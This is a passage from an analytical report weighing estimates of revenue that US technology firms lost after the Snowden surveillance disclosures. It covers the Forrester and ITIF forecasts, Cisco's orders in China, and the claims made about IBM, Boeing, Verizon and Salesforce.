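Forrester published its revised estimate in spring 2015. Staten co-wrote the new study with Ed Ferrara, a security analyst, who presented the results to clients that June. *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* (Ferrara, 2015) projected that American cloud and outsourcing firms would lose $47 billion in potential revenue from foreign companies over three years. Just over $500 million of that was cloud revenue, for the years 2014 to 2016. Traditional outsourcers would lose the other $46.5 billion, about 99% of the total.

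Forrester's $180 billion figure covered providers worldwide, while its later estimate of $47 billion covers only American ones. Staten's figure for American firms in 2013 was $45 billion, so Forrester's estimate of their loss rose by $2 billion. Forrester nevertheless presented the new estimate as a large reduction, and Channelweb's *PRISM impact on cloud was 'overblown'* reported it as a retreat from a forecast of $180 billion in lost cloud sales.

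Forrester changed its estimate of who would lose the money. Staten had assigned all $45 billion to cloud providers and nothing to American outsourcers. Foreign customers accounted for $35 billion of that, but two years later Forrester expected them to withhold only about $0.5 billion from American cloud firms.

That figure is also the right one to compare with Castro's, since both cover what American cloud firms would lose among foreign customers from 2014 to 2016. Castro projected $21.5 billion to $35 billion, which is 43 to 70 times as much. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because Castro's market included online advertising and Forrester may have counted only what companies spend on cloud services. The corrections for advertising and geography lower Castro's range to roughly $9 billion to $15 billion, which is still 18 to 30 times Forrester's figure.

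Forrester's cloud figure may be too low. It is about 0.2% of the $217.7 billion that Castro expected American firms to earn abroad without the disclosures, or about 0.5% of the remainder if roughly half of that was advertising. If the 26% of companies that told Forrester they had halted or reduced spending were typical customers, they would have cut their spending on American cloud services by only 1% or 2% on average. That is strangely little, unless nearly all of the cuts fell on outsourcing.

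Forrester sells the full study, and the public summaries do not explain how it turned survey answers into dollars. The $47 billion is still a forecast, which Forrester projected to the end of 2016 from answers collected halfway through 2014. Telecompaper nevertheless reported it as money that US vendors "will lose". Forrester also had some interest in the outcome, because it had predicted in 2013 that companies would stay with their American providers and improve their own security. Ferrara said the survey had proved that prediction right.

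Two months after the revision, ITIF's *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* (2015) warned of losses far above $35 billion across the whole US technology industry, not only the cloud. That is compatible with Forrester's estimate, which also exceeded $35 billion because it included outsourcing.

### Why outsourcers might lose more than cloud firms

Forrester's estimate implies that American outsourcers would lose about 93 times as much as American cloud firms. Market size explains little of this gap. If outsourcing and hosting together were three times as large as the cloud market, and American firms had a similar share of each, outsourcers would still lose about 30 times as much per dollar of sales.

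Encryption may account for some of the difference. An outsourcer's staff run the customer's systems and often need to read the data to do so. A manufacturer can store encrypted designs on Amazon's servers, but can't easily hand its payroll to an American contractor and keep the salaries secret from that contractor. Outsourcers also handle much of the information customers worried about most. *Fears about Prism's long-term impact on cloud declared "overblown"* (2015) quotes Forrester as finding that companies were moving their most sensitive data, including client records, financial records and intellectual property.

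Outsourcing customers also had more choice than cloud customers. The firms that Ferrara discussed included Wipro of India, CGI of Canada and the services arm of Deutsche Telekom, all established outsourcers that could take over a contract. A company that wanted to leave Amazon in 2014 had few comparable foreign providers. Companies usually invite bids for large outsourcing contracts, so they could exclude American firms by not inviting them, as Staten's French retailer and German manufacturer had done.

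Long contracts make it hard to see how $46.5 billion of business could have moved so quickly. The New York Times noted in March 2014 that most companies were locked into multiyear agreements, so many outsourcing customers could not have left before 2016.

Some of the lost outsourcing business may have had nothing to do with Snowden, because companies were already replacing traditional outsourcing with cloud services before June 2013. Forrester's question also combined cloud services and outsourcing, so the answers alone could not show which of them a company had cut. Forrester must have used other data or assumptions to divide the $47 billion, and the outsourcing figure, which is nearly all of the total, depends on them.

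## Cisco's orders in China and other emerging markets

Cisco's quarterly results provide sales figures, which Castro and Staten did not have. The company told investors how its product orders had changed from a year earlier, often by country, so China can be compared with India, Mexico or Germany. These percentages are measured outcomes, though Cisco reported them, while the reasons its executives gave are only the company's explanation.

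Cisco's financial year ends in late July, so the quarter it calls "Q1 2014" ran from August to October 2013. Orders come before revenue. Frank Calderoni, the chief financial officer, estimated that about 70% of product revenue in any quarter depended on new orders, so roughly 30% came from earlier ones.

### Orders from mid-2013 to 2015

Cisco's first results after the disclosures gave little sign of trouble. Orders from emerging markets grew 8% in the quarter from May to July 2013, according to Cisco's *Q4 2013 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2013), though nearly half of that quarter came before the PRISM stories. Orders in China fell 6%. Japan did worse, and John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, said this was because Japanese telecoms operators had not yet filled the capacity they had bought.

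Cisco's *Q1 2014 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2013) reports that orders fell 18% to 30% in the five biggest emerging markets at the same time. John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, said he had never seen emerging markets move so fast.

The table gives the change in product orders from the same quarter a year earlier. Cisco did not break out every country every time.

| Quarter | China | India | Mexico | Brazil | Russia | All emerging markets |
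|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2013 | −6% | +19% | up at least 10% | about 0% | about 0% | +8% |
| Aug–Oct 2013 | −18% | −18% | −18% | −25% | −30% | −12% |
| Nov 2013–Jan 2014 | −8% | | | | | −3% |
| Feb–Apr 2014 | −8% | −1% | −3% | −27% | −28% | −7% |
| May–July 2014 | −23% | | | −13% | | −9% |
| Aug–Oct 2014 | −33% | +6% | | | | −6% |
| Nov 2014–Jan 2015 | −19% | +11% | +21% | −8% | −16% | +1% |

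The decline in Cisco's orders in China eased to 8% over the winter, according to its *Q2 2014 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2014), and stayed there in the spring. By then orders in India and Mexico had almost stopped falling, as Cisco's *Q3 2014 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2014) shows. Orders in China fell 23% in the summer, according to Business Insider India's *Everything Cisco Is Saying About Emerging Markets Is Depressing* (2014), and Cisco's *Q1 2015 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2014) reported a 33% fall a quarter later. That quarter, orders grew 6% in both India and Germany and 20% in the United Kingdom. Early in 2015 orders were still down 19% in China but up 21% in Mexico, according to Cisco's *Q2 2015 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2015).

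These are changes from the year before, so they compound. Orders in China fell 18% in autumn 2013 and then 33% in autumn 2014, which left them 45% below their autumn 2012 level. Orders in India ended the same period 13% lower.

Cisco's orders in China kept falling through the spring of 2015, but that November the company reported that they were growing again. The growth was from a low base, since orders would have had to rise by about 82% in a year to return to their autumn 2012 level.

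### What Cisco's executives said

In August 2013 Chambers called China a "little bit unique to Cisco" because of issues he said investors already knew about. He didn't name them, but he may have meant the Snowden disclosures, then two months old, or the older dispute over Huawei's access to the American market.

On the November call, Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Barclays, asked Chambers whether worry about the NSA was hurting sales, and pointed out that orders had fallen further in Russia than in China. Chambers replied that it was a factor in China, but that its effect on Cisco's emerging markets as a whole was "fairly nominal". Rob Lloyd, who ran development and sales, said the issue was certainly making customers pause but was "not having material impact", and added that he thought the results reflected this.

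Lloyd's answer seems contradictory unless he meant that customers were postponing orders rather than cancelling them. Postponed orders should arrive later, but in China they did not arrive in either of the next two quarters.

Another analyst, Kulbinder Garcha of Credit Suisse, told Chambers that the problem in China sounded "highly political" and asked how he would fix it. Chambers talked about sales forecasts and business confidence in Washington but did not address China. In February 2014 he attributed the decline there to "economic and political dynamics". Nobody mentioned surveillance on the May and November 2014 calls, although Cisco reported the 33% fall on the November call.

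His phrase "fairly nominal" may not deserve much weight, because he had reason to reassure customers and shareholders, and his other assurances that year did not hold up well. In August 2013 he said he was "extremely confident" about the coming quarter, for which Cisco forecast revenue growth of 3% to 5%, but revenue grew 2%. In November he told investors they would be "disappointed and shocked" if one bad quarter made Cisco change its long-term growth target of 5% to 7%. Cisco cut the target to between 3% and 6% the following month, according to CRN's *Cisco Profit, Sales See Big Drop In Q2*.

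Some of the press went much further than Chambers had. In November, Cisco had warned that revenue would fall by 8% to 10% in the next quarter. Converge Digest, a telecoms news site, later attributed the warning to lower demand in countries such as China "due to fallout from the NSA scandal". Lost sales in China could not have explained the whole fall. Cisco's revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was about $12 billion, so the company was forecasting a fall of $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion. China supplied less than 5% of revenue, or at most about $600 million a quarter. Even if Cisco had lost every Chinese customer, at least 40% of the decline would have had to come from elsewhere.

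### Set-top boxes, new routers and weak economies

Most of the rest came from causes that Chambers described at length on the November call. Orders from service providers, the telecoms and cable companies that buy Cisco's largest machines, fell 13% worldwide. Part of that drop was deliberate, because Cisco was giving up unprofitable contracts for cable television set-top boxes. Orders for the boxes fell by about 20%, which alone took 4 to 5 percentage points off the growth of service provider orders.

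Cisco had also just introduced two high-end routers, the CRS-X and the NCS. Operators test such machines for months before committing to them, so the launches held back orders for several quarters. Chambers also admitted that competitors had taken some of Cisco's business in cheaper routers at the edge of operators' networks.

American service providers had little reason to avoid Cisco for fear of the NSA, yet they cut their orders by 10%, almost as much as service providers worldwide. Foreign distrust can therefore explain only a small part of the fall in orders from service providers, Cisco's weakest line of business.

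The economy also hurt Cisco's orders. Total orders came in $600 million to $700 million below what Cisco had expected, and more than half of the shortfall appeared in the last two weeks of October. The US government had shut down for part of that month while Congress argued over the debt limit. Chambers put the direct cost of the shutdown at about $50 million in federal business, and he believed it had also made executives elsewhere more cautious. In the emerging markets, Cisco missed its forecasts in all ten of its largest countries. Chambers said that his customers in Brazil, both consumer goods companies and manufacturers, were describing the same slowdown in their own businesses. Distrust of US technology after the NSA revelations would not explain a slowdown in those businesses.

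The currencies of several of these countries had also fallen that summer, as investors moved money back to the United States. Within a few months, imported equipment from any manufacturer became more expensive for Indian and Brazilian buyers.

Cisco's *Annual Report 2014* (2014) later gave shareholders much the same account, listing the government shutdown, a possible US default and the slowdown in emerging countries as the headwinds at the start of the year.

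### Comparing China with the other countries

Cisco's orders fell by 18% in each of China, India and Mexico in autumn 2013, which is evidence against a large loss from distrust. China's government had strong reasons to reject American equipment, and Huawei, its national champion, was ready to replace it. India and Mexico had no supplier of that size. If distrust or Chinese policy had been the main cause, orders should have fallen further in China than in the other two countries.

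The disclosures were themselves worldwide news and could have been the common cause, but the later figures make this unlikely for most countries. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, postponed a state visit to Washington in September 2013 over reports that the NSA had spied on her, and Mexico's government also protested. Yet within six months the decline had shrunk to 1% in India and 3% in Mexico, although newspapers were still publishing new documents, including the NSA's hardware catalogue in December. Buyers who had stopped trusting Cisco in October are unlikely to have come back after that.

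Germany is even stronger evidence. Its politicians were among the loudest critics of the NSA, so it is the rich country where one would most expect customers to abandon Cisco. Yet Cisco's German orders grew 5% in the spring of 2014 and 12% in the quarter to January 2015. Orders might have grown faster without the disclosures, and individual customers may have left, but there was no general move away from Cisco's equipment.

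Brazil is harder to judge because its economy was stagnating. Cisco's orders there fell 25% in autumn 2013 and 27% the following spring, long after India and Mexico had steadied. Chambers said other companies were reporting the same trouble in Brazil and Russia. Cisco quite possibly lost some Brazilian orders to distrust, but the order figures alone can't separate that loss from the effect of the slowdown.

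By the autumn of 2014, Cisco's orders in China no longer resembled those in other emerging markets. They were falling by a third while orders in India were growing. The new high-end routers, which had held back sales everywhere, were starting to sell, and China's economy grew by more than 7% that year. The cause of the decline must have been particular to China, and the timing suggests it became much stronger in the late spring or summer of 2014.

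### The photograph of the intercepted router

One candidate is the photograph of NSA staff opening a Cisco shipment, which Greenwald published on 13 May 2014. Cisco held its next earnings call the following day, and nobody asked about the photograph.

On 15 May, Chambers wrote privately to President Obama that operations of this kind would destroy confidence in American technology companies and their ability to sell abroad. He asked for new standards of conduct to restrain the intelligence agencies. The letter, which soon became public, is good evidence that Cisco feared a loss, but it contained no estimate of the amount.

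Cisco also began shipping equipment for its most worried buyers to addresses with no visible connection to them, so that an agency watching for a customer's orders would not know which box to intercept. John Stewart, its head of security, described the practice at a conference in Melbourne in March 2015. Some buyers collected their equipment from the distributor themselves. Stewart conceded that some risk would always remain. These precautions protect a router only while it is in transit, so they do not help a customer who suspects the manufacturer.

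Comparing orders before and after the photograph appeared gives a rough test of its effect. In the quarter before, orders fell 8% in China but grew 5% in Germany and 7% in the United Kingdom. In the quarter after, they fell 23% in China but grew 16% in Germany and 6% in the United Kingdom, according to Converge Digest. Buyers in all three countries had seen the photograph, but only those in China seem to have cut their orders sharply.

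Even for China, the photograph alone is a doubtful explanation. Large network contracts take months to negotiate, so customers must have made many of that summer's decisions before 13 May. On 19 May the US Justice Department also charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and three days later the Chinese government announced that it would start vetting information technology products for security. An official who dropped Cisco in June 2014 could have feared implants, resented the indictments or wanted a reason to buy from Huawei.

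### Fear, retaliation and Chinese suppliers

Only sales lost to fear count as distrust losses, not those lost to retaliation or to a long-standing preference for domestic suppliers.

That preference was well established before Snowden, as the US Trade Representative's complaint of April 2013 shows. The security dispute also predated the disclosures, and Washington had done much to escalate it. In October 2012 the US House intelligence committee published a report on Huawei and ZTE, China's two largest makers of telecoms equipment. The committee concluded that neither firm could be trusted to be free of Chinese state influence. It recommended that US government systems exclude their equipment and urged American companies to use other suppliers.

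Cisco was the natural target for a Chinese response, since it competed directly with Huawei and its routers ran in China's backbone networks. That same month, Chinese media reported that China Unicom, one of the three state-owned operators, had replaced Cisco routers at a backbone site in Wuxi on security grounds. The first PRISM story came eight months later. The motive may well have been real distrust, but the disclosures could not have caused it, so Cisco would have lost these sales without them.

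Some Chinese banks and companies had likewise begun to talk of replacing IBM, Oracle and EMC before June 2013.

The most quoted evidence that Beijing turned against Cisco after Snowden is a Reuters count, published in February 2015, of the Cisco products that China's central government had approved for purchase. The approved list included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014.

This is a striking and measured change, but a narrow one. Ministries used the list for small direct purchases and invited tenders for larger ones, on which Cisco could still bid. The count also covers products, not money, so it doesn't show how much revenue the 60 entries had brought in. Cisco's own figures suggest that the list was a minor part of its Chinese business, because its orders in China fell by only a third in the worst quarter.

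A comparison between 2012 and late 2014 also includes the months between the House report and Snowden's disclosures, when officials could have removed some of the products. To attribute the removals to Snowden, one would need to know how many Cisco products were still on the list in May 2013.

The evidence suggests that the disclosures were only part of the reason Cisco lost orders in China. The Chinese government wanted to reduce its dependence on American network equipment before 2013, and Huawei could supply most of what it needed. The disclosures gave officials a much better argument for switching, and probably some real fear, because they now had documents describing how the NSA tampered with exported routers. The disclosures may also have led to purchases from Huawei sooner than would otherwise have happened. In that case, they cost Cisco the revenue from the intervening years, which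 is less than the value of all the business that moved to Huawei.

In June 2015 Cisco promised to invest more than $10 billion in China over several years, and in September it agreed to set up a $100 million joint venture with Inspur, a Chinese server maker. A local partner can reassure customers who fear hidden access, because Chinese engineers get closer to the equipment. It also gives a Chinese firm a share of the business, which an official interested mainly in domestic industry would have asked for. The deal would have made sense in either case, so we can't tell from the recovery in orders that autumn which motive had been stronger.

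### An upper bound in dollars

The total decline in Cisco's orders in China is an upper limit on the orders it lost there to distrust. Outsiders can calculate that total, but they cannot tell how much of it came from distrust and how much from policy.

Chambers said in August 2013 that China supplied less than 5% of Cisco's revenue. Cisco's revenue was $48.6 billion in the financial year that had just ended, so less than $2.43 billion of it came from China. A common estimate is about $2 billion a year, or $500 million a quarter. Applying the percentages in the table to that estimate gives quarterly orders of about $410 million in autumn 2013 and about $275 million in autumn 2014.

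The loss then depends on what Cisco would have sold in China without the disclosures. The table below shows the loss under three assumptions for the six quarters from August 2013 to January 2015. All amounts are estimates.

| Assumed orders in China without the disclosures | Loss if China was worth $2.0 billion a year | Loss if it was worth $2.43 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The same as actual orders until April 2014, then level with a year earlier | $340 million | $410 million |
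| Level with the year to July 2013 throughout | $640 million | $775 million |
| Growing 10% a year throughout | $1.05 billion | $1.27 billion |

The first row treats the 2013 decline as part of the general slump in emerging markets and counts only the new declines from May 2014, when orders in China diverged from those in India and Mexico. It fits the country comparisons best, but it leaves out any smaller effect in 2013, when Chambers called surveillance a factor in China. The last row is a deliberately high estimate, because orders in China were already falling in the summer of 2013, and Cisco's *Annual Report 2013* (2013) reported revenue growth of only 4% across Asia Pacific, Japan and China in the year before.

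So the upper bound is roughly $1.3 billion over eighteen months, or 1.8% of Cisco's total revenue of about $71 billion in that time. The loss in the middle row is about 1%. Both figures include the sales Cisco lost to Chinese industrial policy, retaliation and Huawei's lower prices, so the part caused by the disclosures must be smaller, probably much smaller.

The calculation is rough in other ways. It applies changes in product orders to a revenue figure that includes services, and it treats all quarters as equal in size. It also stops in January 2015, although orders kept falling for some months afterward. If the last quarter's gap had persisted, each further quarter would have added about $130 million to the middle row.

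Cisco's total revenue fell by $1.5 billion in the year to July 2014, from $48.6 billion to $47.1 billion. Its Chinese orders fell by between $285 million and $350 million over the same year, equal to about a fifth of the revenue decline.

These figures exclude losses outside China. Emerging markets made up a little over 20% of Cisco's product business, which comes to about $5.6 billion a year after subtracting China. Losing 1% of those orders to distrust would have cost Cisco about $56 million a year. Chambers's phrase "fairly nominal" is compatible with a loss of 1% or 2%, which would be too small to see beside swings of 20% or 30% in Brazil and Russia.

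Cisco's dollar exposure was limited mainly because it sold little in China to begin with, but its orders there fell 45%. The same drop would have cost a company that earned a quarter of its revenue in China about 11% of its total sales.

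## Losses reported by IBM, Boeing, Verizon and Salesforce

Other American companies appeared to lose business after June 2013, and two Washington think tanks collected the reports. Kehl and colleagues published New America's list in July 2014, as part of a wider study of how NSA surveillance had harmed the United States. Castro published ITIF's list in June 2015 with Alan McQuinn, a research assistant. The entries range from a web host in Virginia to a $4.5 billion order for fighter jets, and some are much better supported than others.

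### The two lists

ITIF used its examples to argue that the whole American technology industry had "under-performed" because of the disclosures, so the cost would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, the top of its 2013 range for cloud firms. It did not total the examples, and most had no dollar figure to add. Two months later, McQuinn (2015) wrote that the industry had lost market share and was "likely losing more than $35 billion as a result". The Tom's Hardware headline, *Slow Surveillance Reform Has Cost U.S. Tech Companies Over $35 Billion*, dropped the "likely". It presented a forecast for cloud firms as a loss the whole industry had already suffered, although ITIF had not measured any losses in between.

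The lists are also not fully independent. Kehl and colleagues at New America wrote that Qualcomm, IBM, Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard had reported lower sales in China "as a result of the NSA revelations". ITIF repeated this for IBM, Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard but cited only New America's list, so the repetition adds no further evidence.

ITIF described some losses in stronger terms than its sources did. Cisco's chief executive had called surveillance "a factor" in China, but ITIF introduced his words by writing that he had cited the NSA as "the factor" behind steep falls in sales. Other entries were not losses to the American industry. According to ITIF, Birst, an American software company, had to work with "a European-based company" because its European customers did not want their data in North America. But the title of the article that ITIF cites is about Birst's partnership with AWS,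 Amazon's cloud business, in Ireland. So the customers had objected to where their data was stored, and then accepted another American firm to store it.

New America was the more careful of the two. Kehl and colleagues noted that Chinese suspicion of the American government was already high before the disclosures, and wrote that it was too early to tell which changes outside cloud computing would last.

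### IBM's sales in China

IBM announced on 16 October 2013 that its revenue in China had fallen 22% in the July to September quarter. Hardware sales there fell about 40%. The next day IBM's shares fell 6.4%, losing $12.9 billion of market value. Wolf Street's *NSA Revelations Kill IBM Hardware Sales in China* (2013) attributed the drop in sales to the NSA revelations, an explanation that many people later accepted. The blog also pointed to Teradata, an American data analysis firm, which had just warned that its revenue was down 21% in Asia. But Teradata's revenue was also down 19% in the Middle East and Africa, so its troubles were not limited to China.

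IBM gave a different reason. Its chief financial officer, Mark Loughridge, told investors that Chinese state-owned companies and public agencies had slowed their buying while they waited for a national economic reform plan due in mid-November (IBM's *Q3 2013 Earnings Call Transcript* (2013)). He did not mention surveillance in his account of the quarter. His explanation was plausible, since Chinese state enterprises often hold back spending before a major policy change (China Daily (2013)).

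Loughridge supported his explanation with a rough calculation. IBM's revenue in what it calls growth markets had fallen 5%, while he estimated that the industry had grown 5% there, a gap of 10 percentage points. Without the fall in hardware sales in China, IBM's revenue in these markets would have been flat, so he blamed half of the gap on China's reform plan and the other half on IBM's poor execution. This calculation assumes that the plan caused the entire fall in hardware sales in China, so it can't show whether distrust or Chinese competitors contributed.

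He gave no dollar figure for the fall in China, but it can be estimated. IBM's revenue had been about $24.7 billion in the same quarter of 2012. China supplied about 5% of that, so a 22% fall there would be roughly $270 million. Loughridge also said that Chinese hardware alone had taken 1.2 percentage points off IBM's total growth, which implies a fall of about $300 million in hardware and, in proportion, about $410 million in all Chinese sales. The comparison was with an unusually good quarter, in which IBM's Chinese revenue had grown 19%.

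A pause before a party meeting, Loughridge's explanation, can't account for how long IBM's sales in China kept falling. If customers had only been waiting for the plan, they would have placed their delayed orders after reading it, and Loughridge expected demand to recover some time after March 2014. On IBM's January 2014 earnings call, his successor, Martin Schroeter, reported that Chinese revenue had fallen 23% in the last quarter of 2013, and he still blamed the reforms. It fell another 20% in the first quarter of 2014, when Schroeter described most of the trouble in growth markets as "cyclical" (IBM's *Form 8-K* (2014)). That October, Fortune (2014) reported that IBM's sales in China were below even the low sales of a year earlier.

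This doesn't mean the NSA was the cause. Fortune thought the Snowden disclosures were part of the cause, and that Chinese officials had punished American suppliers "under the cover of 'state security'", which suggests that security was a pretext as much as a real fear. IBM's hardware was also selling badly elsewhere. Worldwide revenue from its Power servers fell 37% in the third quarter of 2013 and 31% in the fourth, and mainframe revenue fell 37% in the fourth quarter as customers neared the end of a product cycle.

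Sales in other countries better show how buyers reacted to news of the surveillance. IBM's revenue in Latin America grew in all three quarters, led by Brazil in the last two, just after Brazilians had learned that the NSA had spied on their president. IBM's revenue in Germany returned to growth in early 2014, and Cisco's German orders had also held up. Customers in two of the countries angriest about the NSA kept buying from IBM, so the news was not enough to drive buyers away. In China, the government also wanted domestic suppliers, and it directed many of the buyers.

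Still, IBM acted as if trust was a problem. Its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, spent three days in Beijing in February 2014 meeting officials and state-backed customers. Reuters expected her to stress information security and local partnerships, according to International Business Times' *IBM's Rometty Rebuilds Trust in China After NSA Scandal*. A month later, IBM told its clients in a letter that it had given the NSA no client data under PRISM or any bulk collection programme. SecurityWeek described the letter as a response to clients' concerns. IBM was not among the nine companies on the leaked PRISM slides, although press reports often implied that it was. Some Chinese buyers may have avoided IBM because of that mistake, and those lost sales would still count as losses from distrust.

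New America's entry for IBM is therefore wrong about what the company reported. IBM told investors that sales had fallen but gave a reason other than distrust. Distrust probably contributed, but the evidence for it comes from outsiders and from IBM's efforts to reassure its customers.

### The shareholder lawsuit

In December 2013 a pension fund for Louisiana sheriffs sued IBM in federal court in Manhattan. The fund accused IBM of defrauding investors by hiding how Snowden's disclosures had reduced its sales in China, according to Taipei Times' *Shareholder sues IBM for cooperating with NSA program* (2013). The fund claimed that IBM had lobbied Congress for a law that would let it share Chinese customers' personal data with the NSA, and that Chinese businesses and the Chinese government abruptly cut ties with IBM when the disclosures appeared.

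IBM's general counsel called the allegation in *Louisiana Sheriffs’ Pension and Relief Fund v. IBM* a "wild conspiracy theory" (Weber, 2013). He said the bill was meant to help companies share technical information about cyberattacks, such as malware code. He added that Congress had not passed it, that it did not mention China, and that it had nothing to do with PRISM.

The fund voluntarily withdrew the suit in May 2014, and no court ruled on the claims. According to Stempel's *Shareholder ends lawsuit against IBM over China risks, NSA scandal*, the fund's lawyer wrote that it had investigated further in the United States and China and had received information from IBM's lawyers. The lawyer declined to explain what the fund had learned.

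The withdrawal is modest evidence that IBM did not lose a large amount of business to distrust. If investigators in China had found important customers who left IBM because of the NSA, the fund would have had a good reason to continue. But the fund also needed to show that IBM's executives knew about such losses and concealed them, which is much harder than showing that the losses occurred. It could have withdrawn for that reason alone.

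### Replacing IBM, Oracle and EMC

IBM's later losses in China are hard to separate from "de-IOE", a campaign named after the initials of IBM, Oracle and EMC. Large Chinese banks typically used IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage. ITIF described de-IOE as a government effort to persuade state-owned banks to stop buying from the three American companies, but gave no starting date.

The idea is older than the disclosures. The e-commerce company Alibaba began replacing the three suppliers around 2009, mainly because cheaper servers and open-source software could handle its growing traffic. It switched off its last IBM minicomputer in May 2013, a few weeks before the first PRISM story. Alibaba had shown other Chinese companies that they could manage without IBM. Some of them would have followed even without Snowden, so IBM's lost sales to those companies should not be counted as a cost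 of the disclosures.

However, IBM's Chinese revenue was still growing at 19% a year in the third quarter of 2012, so the movement had not yet reduced its total sales there. A year later, revenue was falling by more than a fifth. The disclosures are a plausible cause because they gave the government a security reason to support a cost-saving project. As at Cisco, they may only have led customers to switch to Chinese suppliers sooner than they would have anyway.

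The Chinese government went further in January 2015, with new rules for companies that sold technology to the country's banks. According to ITIF, the rules required suppliers to disclose their source code, undergo intrusive audits and put encryption keys in the equipment they sold. The government halted the rules that April under American pressure.

The requirements suggest different motives. Inspectors could use source code to look for backdoors, so that demand fits a real fear of American surveillance. Building encryption keys into the product would not block the NSA, and could give Chinese authorities access. ITIF thought the rules were also partly a response to the US government's treatment of Huawei, and that many Western companies saw the rules as an attempt to force them out of the market.

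ITIF identified no sale lost because of the rules, which were in place for only about three months. Some banks may have postponed purchases until they knew what the government would require, and others may have taken the rules as a sign of what it wanted even after the suspension. Either effect would appear in IBM's accounts only as another weak quarter.

### Boeing and Brazil's fighter jets

The largest contract on either list is Brazil's order for 36 fighter jets. In December 2013 Brazil chose the Gripen, from the Swedish company Saab, over Boeing's F/A-18 Super Hornet and the French Rafale. Kehl and colleagues put the contract at $4.5 billion and described Boeing as the previous frontrunner.

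Two people linked the decision to surveillance. An unnamed Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA affair had "ruined it for the Americans". Welber Barral, a former Brazilian trade secretary, suggested to Bloomberg that Boeing would have won if the government had decided a year earlier. Barral was no longer in government and was offering a judgement about what would have happened. ITIF nevertheless wrote, without qualification, that Boeing lost the contract "due to concerns over NSA activities".

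Officially, surveillance played no part in the decision. Celso Amorim, the defence minister, said that Brazil had compared the aircraft on performance, technology transfer, and the cost of buying and maintaining them. Governments have diplomatic reasons to give such an answer, so his statement doesn't rule out surveillance as a factor. But the Gripen was a strong candidate on these criteria. It was the cheapest of the three, and Saab offered to develop the new version jointly with Brazilian industry. Brazilian newspapers had reported in early 2010, more than three years before Snowden's disclosures, that the air force's own evaluation ranked the Gripen first.

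Even if the anonymous official was right, $4.5 billion also overstates Boeing's loss, because Boeing had not won the contract and lost only a chance of winning it. If, for example, the disclosures reduced that chance from 70% to 20%, the expected loss would be half the contract's value, or $2.25 billion. Boeing would also have received the money over many years and spent much of it on building the aircraft.

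President Rousseff may have denied the United States a large order in retaliation for the NSA's spying on her, rather than out of distrust of American products. Or Brazil's military may have worried about relying on American software and spare parts, a concern closer to the fear of remote control that buyers of AI chips might have. The official's remark fits either explanation. IBM's growing revenue in Brazil suggests that the anger did not extend to ordinary purchases of American technology, which Rousseff did not decide herself.

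### Verizon and the German government

Verizon's case is much better documented, because the customer explained its decision. In June 2014 the German government announced that it would end a contract under which Verizon provided internet service to several of its departments. An Interior Ministry spokesman told the Associated Press there were indications that Verizon had to provide "certain things to the NSA", and that this was "one of the reasons the cooperation with Verizon won't continue" (Kehl and colleagues).

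This was a straightforward fear of surveillance, and the ministry had specific grounds for it. The first document that the Guardian published from Snowden's files, in June 2013, concerned the NSA's collection of Verizon's telephone records. American law could also compel Verizon to cooperate, even if its managers in Germany objected.

The spokesman called this "one of the reasons", so the government may have had others. Germany was already reorganising its government networks, and Deutsche Telekom, partly owned by the German state, was to take over the work. The previous August the government had announced plans to strengthen European technology firms. ITIF also mentioned a report in Der Spiegel that German intelligence had cooperated closely with the NSA, so a German supplier offered less protection than the public might have assumed. The stated fear could still have been genuine, because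 a government can cooperate with a foreign agency and object to that agency reading its own ministries' messages.

Neither New America nor ITIF gave a value for Verizon's contract with the German government. It was certainly minor for Verizon, which had revenue of about $120 billion in 2013. The government let the contract run until 2015, so Verizon did not start losing revenue until two years after the disclosures. Other governments with multiyear contracts may have left in the same way, too late to appear on either list.

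Kehl and colleagues also reported that Germany planned to change its procurement rules to bar companies that cooperated with the NSA from federal technology contracts. Such a rule could have cost American firms far more than the loss of one network contract, but Germany had not adopted it as of July 2014.

### Salesforce's $124 million "deficit"

ITIF wrote that Salesforce, which sells cloud software for managing customer relations, "faced major short-term sales losses" and had a deficit of $124 million in the quarter after the revelations. The company's accounts contradict the claim about sales losses. The table shows its results for August to October, as published in Salesforce (2013).

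| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $788 million | $1,076 million |
| Revenue from Europe | $134 million | $195 million |
| Loss before tax | $63 million | $124 million |
| Income tax | $157 million | $0.4 million |
| Net loss | $220 million | $124 million |

Salesforce's sales rose 36%. The $124 million is its net loss, the amount by which costs exceeded revenue. A year earlier, before PRISM became public, the net loss was $220 million, though a large tax charge accounts for most of that earlier loss.

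Salesforce's loss before tax is the fairer comparison, and it doubled because of higher spending. Operating costs rose by $331 million while revenue rose by $288 million, and interest payments nearly tripled. The largest increase in operating costs, $153 million, was in marketing and sales. Operating costs also included $142 million in shares and options for employees, which is more than the net loss but didn't use any cash. Salesforce's operations brought in $138 million in cash.

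Such losses were normal for Salesforce, which had spent heavily for years to grow. The Register's *Life's three certainties* (2016) compared its losses to death and taxes, in a quarter when revenue rose 25%. ITIF took the $124 million figure from a USA Today article with "Salesforce loses money" in its title, and seems to have taken this to mean lost sales.

Salesforce's European revenue grew 46% in dollars, or 39% after removing the effect of exchange rates, compared with 34% in the previous quarter. This revenue should have suffered first if European customers had been leaving. Some of the growth came from ExactTarget, a marketing software company that Salesforce had bought in July, but the accounts do not report ExactTarget's European sales separately. In Asia and the Pacific, growth after removing exchange rates slowed to 17%, from 30% a year earlier. These figures show no sign of a major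 loss from distrust, though fast growth could hide a small one, as it could at any company.

Another ITIF claim about Salesforce may be sound. ITIF reported that a major German insurance company had planned to use Salesforce for its customer database but decided against it after the disclosures. The original source is a December 2013 Huffington Post article. ITIF did not name the insurer or give the contract's value, so the size of the lost sale is unknown, but it is still a far better example than the $124 million.

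### Qualcomm, ServInt and smaller companies

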